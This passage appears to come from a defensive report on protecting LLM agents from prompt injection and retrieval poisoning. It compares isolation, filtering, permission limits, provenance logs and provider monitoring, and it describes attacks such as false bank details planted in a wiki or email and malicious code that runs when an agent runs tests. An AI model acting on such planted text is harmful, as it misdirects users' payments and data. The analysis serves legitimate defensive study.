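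One reason for this design is that text normally stays in the context window after an agent reads it. In four-step tasks without defenses, injections that the agent read at the first step succeeded 60.5% of the time, versus 15.4% at the second and 5.9% at the third. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the agent rereading the instruction at each later step. An early injection also has more steps left in which to cause a tool call, so the figures don't isolate the effect of rereading.

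The researchers then removed parts of AgentSys to see what each contributed. With isolation alone, attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time, and the agent completed 56.10% of tasks when there was no attack. With the checker and the cleaning step but no isolation, attacks succeeded 8.62% of the time. Cleaning every tool result, whether or not anything looked wrong, cut the attack success rate to 0.18% but also cut task completion to 50.85%. Isolation provided much of the protection, and the selective checks helped the agent complete tasks.

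Other isolation designs lost much more utility. CaMeL and IsolateGPT both let no attacks succeed, but CaMeL completed less than half as many tasks as the undefended agent, and IsolateGPT completed only 6.25%. When there was no attack, AgentSys outscored the undefended agent by 0.82 percentage points, which is too small to mean much because it is less than one of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks.

The main result comes from one of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and attackers who refine their prompts usually do better. Wen and colleagues also report that AgentSys remained robust against adaptive attackers. Independent tests would be more convincing, because the researchers were comparing their own design with its rivals.

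The isolation also doesn't fully keep attacker-written text from the main agent. The abstract describes the returned data as "schema-validated", but the main agent checks only that the data is in a readable structured format, so a text field can still contain whatever the attacker wrote. If the wiki gives a false address for the finance office, the worker will return that address in the correct field. The main agent can then use it in its own tool calls, which the checker doesn't examine.

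### What filtering and permission limits each protect

A filter can protect everything the agent produces, including answers that people read and act on, but only if it detects the malicious text. Permission limits work even when that text goes undetected. They restrict only the agent's actions, though, so an assistant with no tools could still show an employee the wrong bank details.

The defenses also differ in how much they disrupt ordinary work. A filter makes mistakes on ordinary documents even when no one is attacking. Suppose that one task in 10,000 involves a planted instruction, a made-up rate. On the AgentDojo figures, PIGuard would prevent about 0.3 successful attacks per 10,000 tasks and cause about 2,000 tasks to fail. Progent would prevent about 0.23 successful attacks and cause about 12 tasks to fail, few enough to be due to chance. A company might accept PIGuard's failure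 rate for an agent that handles secret keys, but probably not for one that books meeting rooms.

Despite these figures, permission limits can be burdensome. Someone has to decide what each agent may do, and tasks that need unusual actions will fail or wait for approval. In its ATLAS advice, MITRE recommends restricting tools once untrusted data enters the context, and considering user confirmation for every action with serious consequences. It also warns that approvals take time, so their number should depend on what is at stake. If people have to approve every harmless action, they may stop reading the requests.

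A limit on what an agent may do can sometimes protect against a falsehood as well as an instruction. If the assistant in the train fare example may send claim forms only to addresses on a fixed list, the false address on the wiki has no effect, even though the model treats it as correct. The limit works because the list doesn't depend on anything the agent reads. Payments could likewise be limited to accounts that the finance office has already confirmed by telephone. Such a list doesn't help when the agent has to deal with someone new.

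A permission limit also fails if the permitted action is harmful. In the experiments with planted code, running the project's tests also ran the attacker's code. Forbidding the agent to run tests would make it useless for that task. Running the tests on an isolated machine, with no real keys and limited network access, would reduce the damage even if the malicious code went unrecognised. MITRE recommends this kind of separation.

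### Records that trace a planted text

Provenance is the record of where a document came from and how it has changed. A retrieval log records a user's question, the passages the search returned and what the agent did next. MITRE recommends keeping a history of every dataset's source and modifications, and logging an agent's intermediate steps, data access and tool use. It links the provenance advice to poisoned training data rather than to RAG poisoning, but its red-teaming advice also suggests improving provenance after a RAG poisoning test.

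These two records help trace a planted text once someone notices that something is wrong, but neither identifies one by itself. Suppose an employee discovers that a claim form went to a false address. The retrieval log shows which wiki passage supplied the address, and the provenance record shows which account added it and when. The company can then check everything else from that account and find every employee who received the same passage. Without the log, it would have to repeat the question and hope that neither the index nor the model's answer had changed.

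The log must include each record's database identifier, not just the title in the text. Otherwise, a false entry inside an email could add the name of a nonexistent document to the log.

A company could also use provenance to decide which sources may answer a question. If answers about bank details could come only from the supplier database, Zenity's email would be excluded however well it matched the question, and the company wouldn't need to detect anything. But employees would get no answer about a supplier missing from the database, and an attacker who could edit the database could still plant false bank details.

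Retrieval logs might also provide a warning, through an alarm that goes off when a new document from outside the company becomes the top result for a question about payments. Genuine changes of bank details would set it off too, though a careful company should check those anyway. Both the source rule and the alarm are proposals that need tests on real mailboxes to show how often they would interrupt ordinary work.

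Logs also create a risk because they contain employees' questions and extracts from private messages, which would be valuable to a thief. Deleting them quickly reduces that risk, but a planted text may sit unused for longer than the logs are kept. A company could keep the provenance records for as long as it keeps the documents and delete the employees' questions sooner.

MITRE advises developers to keep similar records for an agent's memory, logging the source of every change and saving earlier versions so that they can isolate or undo suspicious changes. This would help someone whose assistant stored a company's advertisement after they clicked a "Summarize with AI" button. MITRE doesn't give a measured success rate for this advice.

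### What providers and search engines could see

Model providers can see some preparation that the target can't. An attacker who refines a prompt through a commercial service sends the provider a series of similar drafts, often with tool results that contain instructions. An attacker optimising a text for retrieval would send an embedding provider many variations of it. This optimisation cost less than a dollar per question in Chang and colleagues' experiments. Providers could look for these patterns and investigate the accounts behind them.

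It is unclear how well this monitoring would work. Security teams send similar drafts when they test their own agents, and businesses try different wordings to improve their search pages. The provider sees the text but not where the customer will put it. Monitoring also requires examining customers' private data, and attackers can avoid it by running openly available models on their own computers.

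Search engines are better placed to find malicious web pages, because they often index a page before any agent retrieves it. They can compare it with other sites and see when its text changed. An engine that found a false DeBank page could warn agents or rank the page lower, protecting many companies at once, but it couldn't do anything about an email in a private mailbox. Platforms such as GitHub can search the material they host in the same way. Researchers have found real attacks by searching public GitHub data, though this took a great deal of human review.

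Organisations could also share what they find. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web reused a small number of templates, so a shared list of known wordings could identify many repeats with little effort. This would work best against people who copy old text, most of whom were not trying to steal anything. MITRE recommends threat-intelligence platforms for tracking attackers' tools and infrastructure, but warns that attackers read security companies' reports. It also advises against relying on single clues, such as an address or a phrase, because attackers can easily change them.

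Reports that describe a method should stay useful for longer. A company that learns of false entries inside emails can plant a harmless one in its own system and check whether the agent treats it as a separate document. The result will apply to that system even if the next attacker uses different words.
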